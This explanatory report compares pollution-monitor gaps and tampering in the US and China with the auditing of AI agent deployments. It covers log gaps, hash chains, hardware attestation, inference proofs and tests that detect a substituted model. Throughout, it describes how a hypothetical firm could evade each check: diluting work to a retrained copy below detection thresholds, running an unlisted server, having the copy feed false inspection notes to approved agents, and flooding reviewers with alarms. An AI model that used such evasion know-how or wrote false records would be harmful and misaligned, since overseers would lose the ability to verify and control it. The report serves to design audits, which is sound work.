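### Monitors that stop on bad days

In the United States, state and local agencies run the air monitors, and they have an interest in low readings. Most monitors for fine particles now run every day, but the EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to 25% of its required readings in a quarter, which allows for repairs and power cuts.

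An agency can lower a monitor's average for fine particles by choosing which days to switch it off. If a 90-day quarter has 70 days at 8 micrograms per cubic meter and 20 days at 16, the average is 9.8, above the annual limit of 9. If the monitor is off for the 20 bad days, the average drops to 8, and only 22% of the readings are missing. The agency can't escape a bad result by switching the monitor off for most of the quarter, because the EPA needs only 11 days of readings to find that an area breaks the annual limit.

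Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors with this pattern, beginning with one in Jersey City. In September 2013, a deliberate closure of lanes to the nearby George Washington Bridge caused five days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction.

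Mu and colleagues treated local pollution alerts as a sign that officials expected bad air. They compared the Jersey City monitor's record around 21 alerts with its record in the weeks before and after. The monitor normally delivered data on 88% of days. In the seven days around an alert, the rate fell by 10 percentage points, and on the alert day and the day before it fell by 29 points, or about a third. The researchers then moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, and chance produced a seven-day change that large in 1.4% of the trials.

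The same test flagged 11.7% of 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. About 5% would be expected by chance alone, and the excess came from monitors that stopped more often around alerts. Flagged monitors were more common in counties that already broke a limit. Fourteen metropolitan areas had 60% of the flagged monitors, and in the Phoenix area the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors.

EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The researchers doubt this, since any such maintenance made the monitors miss the peaks. Whatever the motive, the record understates the pollution. Similarly, when a firm's logs are missing, an auditor can refuse to count the missing hours in the firm's favor before proving why they are missing.

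The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020, using estimates of fine-particle pollution that combine satellite data, weather and ground readings. Estimated pollution was about 4% higher when daily monitors were offline and about 9% higher when every-third-day monitors were offline. The result for every-sixth-day monitors, where Zou had found a small gap in earlier years, was inconclusive.

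These averages are rough because the analysis accounted only for whether a monitor was on or off and included days with wildfire smoke. A separate check of each site found significantly worse air on offline days at 151 of 423 intermittent sites but 22 of 609 daily ones, so most daily monitors showed no sign of the problem. The inspector general cautioned that the results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". The EPA said that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses.

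The inspector general recommended that the EPA stop publishing the schedule for intermittent monitors and regularly screen for suspicious sites using satellite data or similar sources. The EPA stopped posting future dates in December 2024 and promised a screening tool for fine particles by the end of January 2026. Hiding the schedule makes it harder for a factory to time its emissions, but it doesn't prevent an agency from switching off its own monitor, so screening matters more for continuous monitoring.

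Few people were reading the data in detail. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff selected about 20 data points for close review. The inspector general estimated that the agency would have submitted some 446,000 entries for fine particles alone over the three years such an audit covers, including nearly 3,000 codes explaining missing readings.

### Power plants and city monitors in China

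China requires many large polluters to install instruments in their chimneys and upload the readings every hour. In July 2014, stricter limits on sulfur dioxide took effect for existing coal-fired power plants. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the plants' readings with measurements from a NASA satellite. The comparison used 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 km, so that the satellite should be able to detect a change in the plant's emissions.

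In most regions, the new limit was 200 milligrams per cubic meter. Plants there reported a 32.5% fall in sulfur dioxide, and the satellite data showed a 20.8% fall. The most polluted and populous regions had a limit of 50 milligrams. Plants in these regions reported a 51% fall, while the satellite data showed almost no change. (Karplus and colleagues measure changes in log points, so the 51% corresponds to an ordinary fall of about 40%.)

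The two sources need not match exactly, because a satellite picks up sulfur dioxide from everything in the area. But if the two sources had been related in the strict regions as they were elsewhere, the satellite data would have shown a fall of about 33%. The sample for the strict regions was small, with 190 monthly observations compared with 711 in the others.

False or selectively missing readings could explain the mismatch. Plants in the strict regions often reported much better compliance after a gap in their data. These gaps lasted 19 days on average, and the plants blamed them on faulty pollution controls. The penalty for falsifying data had also been lower than the penalty for breaking the limit. However, some plants may have moved production to boilers without instruments, in which case every reading could have been true. Many plants were also reporting their own violations, since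 nearly half of those in the strict regions had still not met the new limit by June 2016 according to their readings.

City officials in China had been understating pollution too. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared reported levels just before and just after the government automated each of 654 monitoring stations. Reported PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The stations were in 123 cities, according to the American Economic Association. They were automated on different days, so a sudden change in the weather or the economy can't easily account for the jump.

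Automation made it hard for officials to change the numbers, but local governments still ran the pollution monitoring stations and could interfere with the equipment. In late 2016 the central government handed about 1,500 stations to six private firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments then bought significantly more from whichever firm was monitoring them. After these purchases, pollution readings on the ground fell but satellite readings did not, according to the summary in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (Yang, 2026). Fisman and colleagues estimate that this undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvements in the affected cities.

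Yang is not convinced that the purchases prove collusion. Local governments have their own monitors, and hiring a firm that already works in the city may be convenient. The satellite data also average pollution over 10 km, so a city that moved its polluters a few kilometers from a station could produce the same pattern without tampering with the equipment.

Tampering was less in doubt in Linfen, a city in Shanxi province. According to Yang, people there blocked the air inlets, sprayed water on the sensors and pointed electric fans at the sampling ports, which lowered readings by 30% to 50%. In 2018 the authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and employees of the monitoring firm.

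### Gaps, false feeds and unread alerts in AI logs

A rule that allowed 25% of logs to go missing would not catch the invented firm. The retrained copy does 5% of the work, so the firm could withhold all of the copy's logs and still deliver 95% of the total.

The US Acid Rain Program, which requires power plants to have allowances for their sulfur dioxide emissions, makes gaps in monitoring data expensive. According to Mu and colleagues, if a plant has readings for less than 90% of hours, the program fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. The plant then needs allowances for more pollution than it probably emitted, so it has a good reason to keep its instruments working. Mu and colleagues link this rule to the program's near-perfect compliance.

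An auditor could apply the same idea by counting every task without a log entry as the work of an unapproved model. This is harsh on an honest firm whose logging server crashes. The firm could clear itself with evidence from elsewhere, such as a cloud provider's records of which model file its machines loaded, but an explanation alone should not be enough. The penalty for losing logs also has to be at least as large as the penalty for using an unapproved model, or a firm that uses one will choose to lose its logs.

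Mu and colleagues also tried a milder method, estimating missing readings from monitors within 20 miles. It could fill only 39% of the gaps they studied. The method relies on nearby monitors measuring similar air, so it would not work at all for AI, where one agent's configuration is no guide to another's.

Their test for timing is easier to adapt. Suppose the firm's logging fails on ten days in a year. The last three days of each month make up about a tenth of the year, so about one failure should fall on those days. If six do, the odds of that happening by chance are less than one in 5,000. The firm may have an innocent reason, such as heavy traffic when it closes its accounts, but the auditor would know which days to investigate first.

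Complete logs can still cover only some of the agents, just as some Chinese plants had boilers without instruments. Water monitors on rivers detect only pollution from upstream, and He, Wang and Zhang describe how this gave Chinese officials an incentive to regulate polluters upstream of a station more tightly than those downstream. The invented firm could similarly enroll its best-behaved agents and leave the others out. Customers' records could again help the auditor by showing which accounts made changes but were not linked to an enrolled agent.

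The firm may edit the feed even for enrolled agents. An auditor can guard against this by requiring each log entry to include a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short string that software computes from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data produces a different string. If the auditor receives the latest hash every few minutes, the firm can't rewrite an older entry without creating a mismatch in the chain of hashes. Like a nightly copy of the logs, this does not stop the firm from making a false entry originally, which is equivalent to putting water on the sensor. Signed measurements from processors are meant to take the reading closer to the model.

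The firm also should not be able to see the auditor's alarms. In 2017, Texas gave a company air readings at five-minute intervals, which the company allegedly used to adjust its emissions and reduce what a nearby monitor detected. Oklahoma withdrew the company's access to similar data after receiving a similar allegation. If the invented firm could see how close it was to triggering an alarm, it could send work to the retrained copy until just before the alarm went off.

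Someone then has to review the alarms. Suppose software checks each of the 1,000 agents every hour, or 24,000 checks a day, and a false alarm takes 20 minutes to resolve. If 0.1% of the checks raise a false alarm, one full-time reviewer can handle the resulting 24 a day. If 1% do, the auditor needs ten reviewers. When there are too few, they start closing alarms without looking, and the firm could trigger harmless alarms to hide a real change.

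An auditor can, with the agreement of a few senior managers, make a harmless but unapproved change to one agent and time how long the reviewers take to notice. Reviewers should also check a random sample of records that raised no alarm, because the rules cover only the kinds of cheating that somebody anticipated.

Reviewers also need to be independent of the operator. A monitoring company that sells the operator other services has a reason to overlook problems, as Arthur Andersen had at Enron. The monitoring contract could forbid such sales or require both companies to disclose them.

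### Monitoring without reading the work

Operators may object that constant monitoring would expose their trade secrets and the personal data their agents handle. But an auditor can check a good deal without reading what the agents read or write:

| What the auditor collects | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the model weights, system prompt and filter settings | A file that differs from the approved one | A different file doing the work on another machine |
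| Times of configuration changes and restarts | Unreported changes, or changes just before an audit | Whether a change did any harm |
| Number of tasks and model calls for each agent | Work that is missing from the logs | Which model did the work |
| Names of the tools each agent used | Use of a tool the auditor had not approved | Misuse of an approved tool |
| Number of requests the safety filters blocked | A filter that somebody relaxed | Harmful requests the filters never caught |

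A hash reveals almost nothing about a large file such as the model weights, but a short system prompt is easier to guess, because someone could hash many likely prompts and look for a match. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random value to the prompt before hashing it, and giving that value only to people allowed to see the prompt.

The other items in the table can be sensitive too. A competitor could use task counts to work out how busy the firm is. A log showing that a personnel agent opened a file minutes after a meeting might identify the employee involved. The firm could run the monitoring software on its own machines and send out only the results of each check. The auditor would see less private information, but would have to trust that the firm had not altered the software.

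None of this can establish whether a safety record is true. Somebody has to read the record and compare it with the equipment, as financial auditors read payrolls and contracts under a duty of confidentiality. Reading a sample is usually enough. The firm can keep the text on its own servers and send the auditor a hash of each record as soon as an agent writes it. If the auditor later picks 59 records, the firm has to produce text that matches their hashes, so it can't rewrite an awkward record before handing it over. The other 2.4 million or so stay private. If the firm claims to have lost one of the 59, the auditor should treat it as a gap in the logs and count it against the firm.

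## Can hardware attestation show which model is doing the work?

An auditor who receives a hash of the model file every few minutes still has to trust the program that computes it. If the invented firm controls that program, it can keep sending the approved model's hash while the retrained copy does the work. Hardware attestation relies instead on a processor with its own signing key, which the firm is not supposed to be able to read.

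### The steps of an attestation

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published it as an informational guide rather than a formal standard. It describes three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the machine. For the invented firm, the attester would be a server that runs agents, the verifier would be the auditor's software, and the relying party might be the firm's bank.

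A typical attestation works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives the processor a private signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the certificate can check a signature, but only the processor can make one.
2. During the audit, the auditor hashes every approved file, including the model weights. These hashes serve as the approved fingerprints.
3. When the server starts, code built into the hardware hashes the first program before running it. That program hashes the next one, and so on up to the program that runs the model, which hashes the weights as it loads them.
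4. The verifier sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
5. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprints and the random number.
6. The verifier checks the signature, the number and the fingerprints, and tells the relying party whether they match the approved ones.

Without the random number, the firm could save a valid report in March, change the model in April and keep sending the March report.

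Hashing the programs in order protects against a different trick, in which the firm rewrites the program that runs the model to report the approved fingerprint whichever model it loads. The operating system has already recorded the rewritten program's own fingerprint, and the verifier finds that it doesn't match the approved version.

A matching fingerprint is useful only if the auditor knows what the program does, so Cai and colleagues want the program that runs the model to be open source, while the weights can stay secret. An outsider who sees the same fingerprint every day knows the weights have not changed, but learns nothing about how the model behaves. *Attestable Audit* (2026) links a secret model's fingerprint to a certificate of its test results, such as its score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in text. A customer could then check that the model on the server is the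 one that received the score, without seeing the weights.

### Changes after loading

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces a report. Security engineers call this the "time of check to time of use" problem. Suppose the server hashes the model file at 8:00 and reads the file from disk again at 9:00 to start more agents. If somebody swaps in the retrained copy at 8:30, the new agents run that copy, but the report still contains the fingerprint from 8:00. Sending a new random number does not help, because it shows only that the signature is recent, and the measurement being signed may be weeks old.

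The server's software has to close this gap. It can copy the weights into protected memory, hash them there and run the agents only from that copy. If it later loads an adapter or another model, it should add the new hash to the evidence the processor signs. Cai and colleagues suggest that the software check the hash every time it uses a model with a particular name. The auditor would have to read the source code to confirm that the software does all this.

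### Prompts, filters and other machines

A report that covers only the weights would not reveal a change to the agents' instructions or filters, so the other parts of the approved configuration need their own measurements:

| Part | How attestation could cover it | What could still change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Hash every file as the software loads it | A file that the software loads without hashing |
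| System prompt | Hash the text and include it in the signed report | Instructions that another program adds to a task |
| Safety filters | Measure the filter program and its thresholds | A filter on another machine that produces no report |
| Tool permissions | Hash the list of permitted tools | Rights that an administrator grants on the file server |
| Routing | Measure the router's program and rules | Tasks that never pass through the router |

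Agents often depend on several machines. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in large network routers, where each slot produces its own evidence and a main slot collects it for the verifier. The invented firm would need reports from both the machine that runs the model and the one that filters the agents' requests.

Frequent updates make attestation harder. If an honest firm adjusts its filters every week, the auditor has to approve a new fingerprint each time, or the verifier will reject a machine that has nothing wrong with it. The auditor could instead approve a range of filter thresholds in advance, and the measured software could reject any setting outside that range.

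### Trust in the chip

Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Someone who obtained a signing key, at the factory or later, could produce false reports. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, lists the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to indirect leaks among the things a customer has to trust.

Researchers have broken some trusted hardware when they had physical access to it, and a firm under audit may have that access because it owns the machines. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not the same device under someone else's control. The auditor could keep a list of the specific processors it accepts and require the firm to rent its machines from a cloud provider. The firm's staff could not then touch the hardware, but the auditor would have to trust the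 cloud provider not to help them.

### Work on an unlisted machine

Even if the hardware is secure and the measurements are complete, an attestation report shows only that one machine runs the approved configuration, not that all the firm's work goes through such machines.

The retrained copy does 5% of the firm's 2.4 million tasks a year, which is 120,000, or about 14 an hour. If each task requires 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), the copy must produce fewer than eight tokens a second. In a test by Cai and colleagues, a small model on a single graphics processor produced 117 a second while handling one request at a time. The firm could therefore run a small model on one extra server that the auditor doesn't know about. Every registered server could pass every check all year, and every report would be accurate, because the checks wouldn't cover the extra server.

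The auditor needs a way to connect each piece of work to the machine that did it, which neither more frequent reports nor a better chip would provide.

### Signing each output

The agents' software can make this connection by signing what it produces. When it starts in protected memory, it creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in that memory, and the processor's signed report includes the public key or its hash. Cai and colleagues use such a pair to let customers confirm that they have connected to the measured program. The firm's agents could also sign each record with the private key, so that anyone with the report could trace the record to the approved configuration. If the firm restarted the server with the retrained copy, the software would create a new pair of keys, and its report would show the wrong fingerprint.

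The firm must never hold the private key. Song rejects ordinary signed receipts as evidence because the signer is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that signs individual answers. An auditor's test first runs inside protected hardware, and the system publishes the result with the model's hash in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, the protected software checks that the weights match the log and stops if they do not. Each answer comes with an attestation covering the model's hash, the customer's prompt, the answer and the test result. The customer can keep this as evidence in case the model later proves faulty.

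Signing the prompt as well as the answer helps expose another way around the check. The retrained copy could write a false inspection note and pass it to an approved agent as if it came from a technician. The agent might enter the note without detecting that it was false, and the record would carry a valid signature. But the signed prompt would show the auditor where the agent got the information, and the auditor could ask the technician whether the inspection took place.

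### Refusing unsigned actions

The retrained copy can keep producing unsigned records if nobody rejects them. Birkholz and colleagues mention a bank that might refuse to transact with a machine whose state it cannot verify, and industrial equipment that accepts commands only from approved software. The invented firm's bank and customers could similarly reject unsigned records.

Suppose an agent requests a payment and the bank sends it a one-time number. The agent signs this number together with the amount and the recipient, so the firm cannot reuse an old signature for another payment. The bank then checks that the auditor's verifier has accepted the agent's key, but does not need to see the model or understand its settings. The retrained copy on the unlisted server has no accepted key, so the bank refuses its payments.

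The effect of refusing unsigned actions depends on how much of the work outsiders must accept. Suppose 1.8 million of the 2.4 million tasks end in an invoice, a payment or a certificate for a customer, and the other 600,000 end in the firm's own files. If the retrained copy does 5% of each group, outsiders who refuse unsigned actions stop 90,000 of its 120,000 tasks. The firm could send those tasks to approved agents instead, but those agents would refuse the ones that involve an obvious falsification.

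The other 30,000 records would stay inside the firm. A computer could check the signature on every internal record, but the auditor would need a complete list of those records, which the firm keeps. Regulators could reduce the problem by treating an unsigned safety record as if the inspection had never happened. The firm would then gain nothing from a false record unless an approved agent signed it.

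Banks and customers will also need a procedure for when the signing system fails. An honest firm still has to pay its staff if a server breaks down, so its bank might accept a payment that a manager signs personally. A dishonest firm could misuse this exception by having a manager approve everything the retrained copy produces, which would take about 250 approvals a day at 90,000 actions a year. The bank could report the number of exceptions to the auditor, who would notice a firm that used them every day. A named manager would also be responsible for each one.

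The bank has to decide how long an approval of an agent's key remains valid. Birkholz and colleagues compare one option to a passport, which the agent obtains from the verifier and shows to each bank. This works even when the verifier is unavailable, but the information in it can go out of date. The bank can instead send the evidence to the verifier each time, as an employer might order a background check. The result is more current, but payments stop when the verifier is unavailable. A passport that expires after an hour would be a reasonable compromise if the agent's software loses its key whenever its configuration changes.

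### Current systems and their cost

Cai and colleagues turned to trusted hardware after finding that a provider could evade many tests based on a model's answers. They ran Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor with and without its protected mode. Protection reduced the number of tokens per second by 2.9% with 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with only one. It also delayed the first token of an answer by 9% to 16%, or about a hundredth of a second. A busy operator would hardly notice the slowdown, although a larger model spread over several processors might behave differently.

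Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which protect programs on an ordinary processor but not on a graphics processor. Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics processor. A 500-token record would take the prototype about four and a half minutes. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $0.12 on the graphics processor, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave and $5.80 in the enclave. Switching to an ordinary processor therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and adding the enclave slightly more than doubled it again. They expect that a production system with protected graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

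They also suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but increases the risk of leaks, because a flaw in any one system could expose the model or the test questions.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) proposes a way to use graphics processors that have no protected mode. The graphics processor does the heavy calculations for attention, the part of a language model that relates the words in a text to one another. A trusted ordinary processor checks the results before using them. An operator could keep its existing graphics processors, but the auditor would still have to trust the ordinary processor.

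The main obstacle for many operators is that they rent their models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that cloud companies already offered protected machines, but none of the four major AI vendors it examined offered attestation through its API. It rates the technology as "near-term" and estimates that vendors could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on protected machines, but presents them as a way to secure model weights and users' data, not as a way for outsiders to check which model is running. An operator that runs its own copy of a model could start sooner by renting protected machines.

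None of this amounts to AAL-4, the level of AI audit meant to rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 technically infeasible for now.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof can show, without relying on a chip's signing key, that a particular model produced an answer. The operator first publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the model's weights. After the model answers, the operator's software calculates a proof that the committed weights, applied to the prompt, produce that answer. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the whole calculation. A proof that also keeps the weights secret is a zero-knowledge proof.

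These proofs used to be impractical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 7 billion weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model that caused the confusion on LMArena.

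In November 2026, Anthropic and academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens a second from the same model on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check using 24 threads, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. One use Anthropic proposes, according to Infobae, is supporting regulators who allow only approved models.

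FlashProve is still a research prototype. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for an agent that has to read a long maintenance history. It also proves answers from a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token, whereas ordinary systems use rounded decimals and often choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers from an ordinary system matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. An honest firm would therefore have to run the whole-number version in its daily work, and the auditor would have to test and approve that version.

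*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that can prove texts of up to 16,384 tokens and also checks random choices. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. In one test, the whole-number model's top choice matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions. If each position were independent, a 20-token answer would match completely only about 5% of the time.

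If each of the invented firm's 2.4 million tasks were one 4,096-token request, proving them all with Sable would cost about $154,000 a year and produce about 340 terabytes of proofs. Because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to reveal secret weights. The firm would produce that many in about three days.

An auditor could ask for far fewer proofs. If the firm has already sent hashes of every prompt and answer, the auditor could pick 59 tasks, enough for a 95% chance of finding the retrained copy, and ask for proofs of only those. These would cost less than $4 to produce. The firm could not prove that the approved model wrote one of the copy's answers unless the approved model would have written exactly the same thing. Proofs would cost more for agents that call their model many times per task, but the auditor would still need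 only a small sample.

Song proposes checking ordinary decimal calculations by proving a random selection of steps within each answer, so a small rounding difference would not make an honest answer fail. Under the default settings, however, a provider can alter just under half of the calculation in an answer without violating the guarantee. Sending a whole task to a very different model would exceed this limit, but using a copy with only a few retrained layers might not. Reducing the limit from 50% to 10% increases the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

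Methods that need less computation rely on stronger assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes one that records a commitment to the model's internal calculations in 5.8 milliseconds and lets a checker verify selected parts in about 12 milliseconds. Its security depends on assumptions about how distinguishable different models' internal values are, so an auditor would have to test whether those assumptions hold for a lightly retrained copy.

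Proofs have the same coverage gap as hardware attestation. The firm could prove every answer from its approved agents and say nothing about the unlisted server. A bank could require a proof for each payment, but checking a FlashProve proof takes many seconds, while checking a signature takes a fraction of a second. For now, it would be more practical for banks to check signatures on every transaction and for auditors to request proofs for a small random sample.

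## Can an unannounced check identify a model from its answers?

Signatures and proofs depend on software that the operator has agreed to install. Without it, and without access to the machines, an auditor can only study the text the agents produce. Several research groups have studied this problem for customers concerned that a commercial AI service is secretly using a cheaper model.

### The null hypothesis and the two kinds of error

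The test's null hypothesis is that all the answers come from the approved model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce many answers, and the auditor has to compare their probabilities. Cai and colleagues define a provider as honest if its system gives every answer the same probability as the advertised model would, for every prompt that users are likely to send. Substitution means that the probabilities differ for at least some prompts.

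An auditor may accuse an honest firm because of a false alarm or clear a dishonest one because of a miss. The auditor usually sets the acceptable rate of false alarms first, often at 5%. The test's power is the chance that it detects a real substitution at that rate.

With dilution, only a fraction ε of requests goes to the other model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, write the distribution of answers as

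Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

where P is the distribution for the approved model and R the one for the substitute. The null hypothesis is that ε = 0. For the invented firm ε is 0.05, so about ten answers in 200 come from the retrained copy.

A single answer rarely reveals which model wrote it. Suppose a substitute model writes a fraction ε of the answers, and a fraction q of its answers contain an oddity the approved model almost never produces. If δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitute, ln(1/δ)/(εq) queries are enough, so the number needed grows with 1/ε. If both models produce the oddity but at different rates, the number grows with 1/ε². Cutting the substitute's share from 50% to 5% then requires about 100 times as many queries, instead of ten times.

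### Comparing two sets of answers

The simplest check is to have both models always choose their most probable next token and compare their answers. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts and two small models. The answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of rounding on graphics processors and differences in the software running the models.

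Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a more tolerant comparison in 2024, called model equality testing. The auditor needs only the text of the answers being tested and a trusted copy of the model to produce a set of reference answers. Software measures how often answers agree, token by token, within each set and between the two sets. If the same model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should agree about as often as answers from the same set. The software then shuffles the answers between the sets many times and repeats the measurement to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

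A provider can easily defeat this test by substituting a cheaper model for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely and cost less to run. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider.

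The test also wrongly flags honest providers who use different settings. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran it on five honest services under six combinations of system prompt, temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks words) and added documents. It raised 29 false alarms in 30 trials.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues' own method asks models about moderately obscure facts. Most models know common facts, and a model asked about something far too obscure tends to give a different answer each time. The method uses questions between these extremes, which one model keeps answering the same way while others answer differently. The repeated answer can be wrong. One question for GPT-5.4 asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a silicon compound, and the stored answer is 126 °C.

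The auditor needs access to a trusted version of the model but not to its weights. The trusted version proposes questions, and software keeps the ones that the trusted version answers consistently. The software can also drop any question that a small model answers the same way. The auditor then asks the trusted version the remaining questions again to measure how often it contradicts itself.

For GPT-5.4, the set had 317 questions and the model contradicted itself on about five. So small a count gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, so the test assumes the rate could be as high as 4.1%. It therefore raises an alarm only when there are at least 20 mismatches.

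In the main trial, Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models and detected all 155 substitutions by a model that was cheaper or in the same price class. Retests of the 16 genuine models, and of 28 genuine models in September 2026, produced no false alarms. Once the questions exist, checking GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried, costs about $0.67.

The headline result for dilution, a 95% chance of detection when the substitute answers 15% of requests, is the best case. Depending on the pair of models, a budget substitute had to answer between 15% and 34% of requests for detection to reach 95%, and a substitute in the same class as the original had to answer between 22% and 55%. These figures come from a simulation that mixed stored answers, with every question asked twice.

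The invented firm's 5% is below that range. If a substitute disagreed with half of GPT-5.4's stored answers, giving it 5% of the questions would raise the expected number of mismatches from five to about 13, which is fewer than the 20 the simple test requires.

### Requests for random numbers

In IRIS, a method by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, the auditor asks the model for random digits or coin flips. Each model deviates from randomness in its own way. Software converts every reply into 179 measurements, such as how often each digit appears and how long the runs are, then scores how unusual the reply would be for the approved model. Beforehand, the auditor tries the questions on known models to estimate how many queries are needed for a given level of reliability.

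The test covered 17 models, which make 272 pairs of an advertised model and a substitute. When the substitute wrote 30% of the replies, 80 queries detected it 85% of the time on average across 218 of the pairs, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average excludes the other 54 pairs, many of them closely related models, because their replies were too hard to tell apart. If the substitute's share were 5%, it would write only four of the 80 replies.

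IRIS also works only if the model's settings allow some randomness. At temperature zero, a model repeats the same string, so asking again adds no evidence. Operators may well run record-keeping agents at temperature zero because they want consistent entries.

The method is sensitive to how a provider hosts a model. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute to real differences in compression and low-level software. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, IRIS flagged four of 16 genuine models.

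### Scoring ordinary work with the approved weights

Fang's and Zhang's methods send special questions, which a router might learn to recognize. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead scores replies to everyday prompts, but the auditor must have the approved model's weights.

The auditor's software runs each prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and records the probability that copy assigns to every token. From these probabilities it calculates a score for how surprising the reply is compared with a typical one, measured in standard deviations. Honest providers choose different temperatures and repetition penalties, which tend to shift the scores of all replies together. The software therefore looks for the temperature at which the batch's scores average about zero, then counts the replies that still score above three.

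The auditor sets the limit by generating honest replies under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the most lenient result. For Qwen3.8-27B with long replies, the limit was five surprising replies in 200.

Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 honest services running one of two models. With 200 requests, no service had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. Power depended heavily on the substitute, as these results for Qwen3.8-27B with long replies show:

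| Substitute | Power at a 5% share | Power at 10% | Power at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model of a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

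The last two rows concern the same older model. When served from the developer's platform, it was almost undetectable even with 400 requests, so a check that detects a substitute in one installation may miss it in another.

The legitimate configurations must also be realistic. When Mei and colleagues left out repetition penalties, the false alarm rate for the developer's own service rose to 26.9% on short replies.

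One service that discloses in its documentation that it adds its own system prompt failed 79% of the checks with short replies and 99% with long ones. Such failures are a nuisance for a customer who only wants to know which model is answering, but they could be useful to an auditor of an AI workforce, because an unapproved system prompt is a departure from the approved configuration.

### A secret mark in the text

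An auditor who meets the operator before deployment can prepare a mark to look for later. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put this mark in the short summary of reasoning that some models show beside an answer. A secret key selects a different set of words for each approved model. The auditor then trains a small adapter that makes the model use those words a little more often in its summaries.

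Suppose the set normally makes up 25% of the words and the adapter raises that to 40%. In a 100-word summary, the difference is about 3.5 standard deviations, so one summary would be fairly strong evidence. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that they reliably detected models from another family or of another size, with low false alarm rates. The method showed limits under heavy rewriting and attempts to forge the mark.

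The mark identifies only the model that wrote the summary, so the invented firm could have the retrained copy write a false record and the approved model write the summary. The method also requires that the firm be able to use the adapter but not copy it, for instance because the auditor hosts it. If the firm could attach the adapter to the retrained copy, the copy's summaries would probably carry the mark too.

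### A copy retrained to stop refusing

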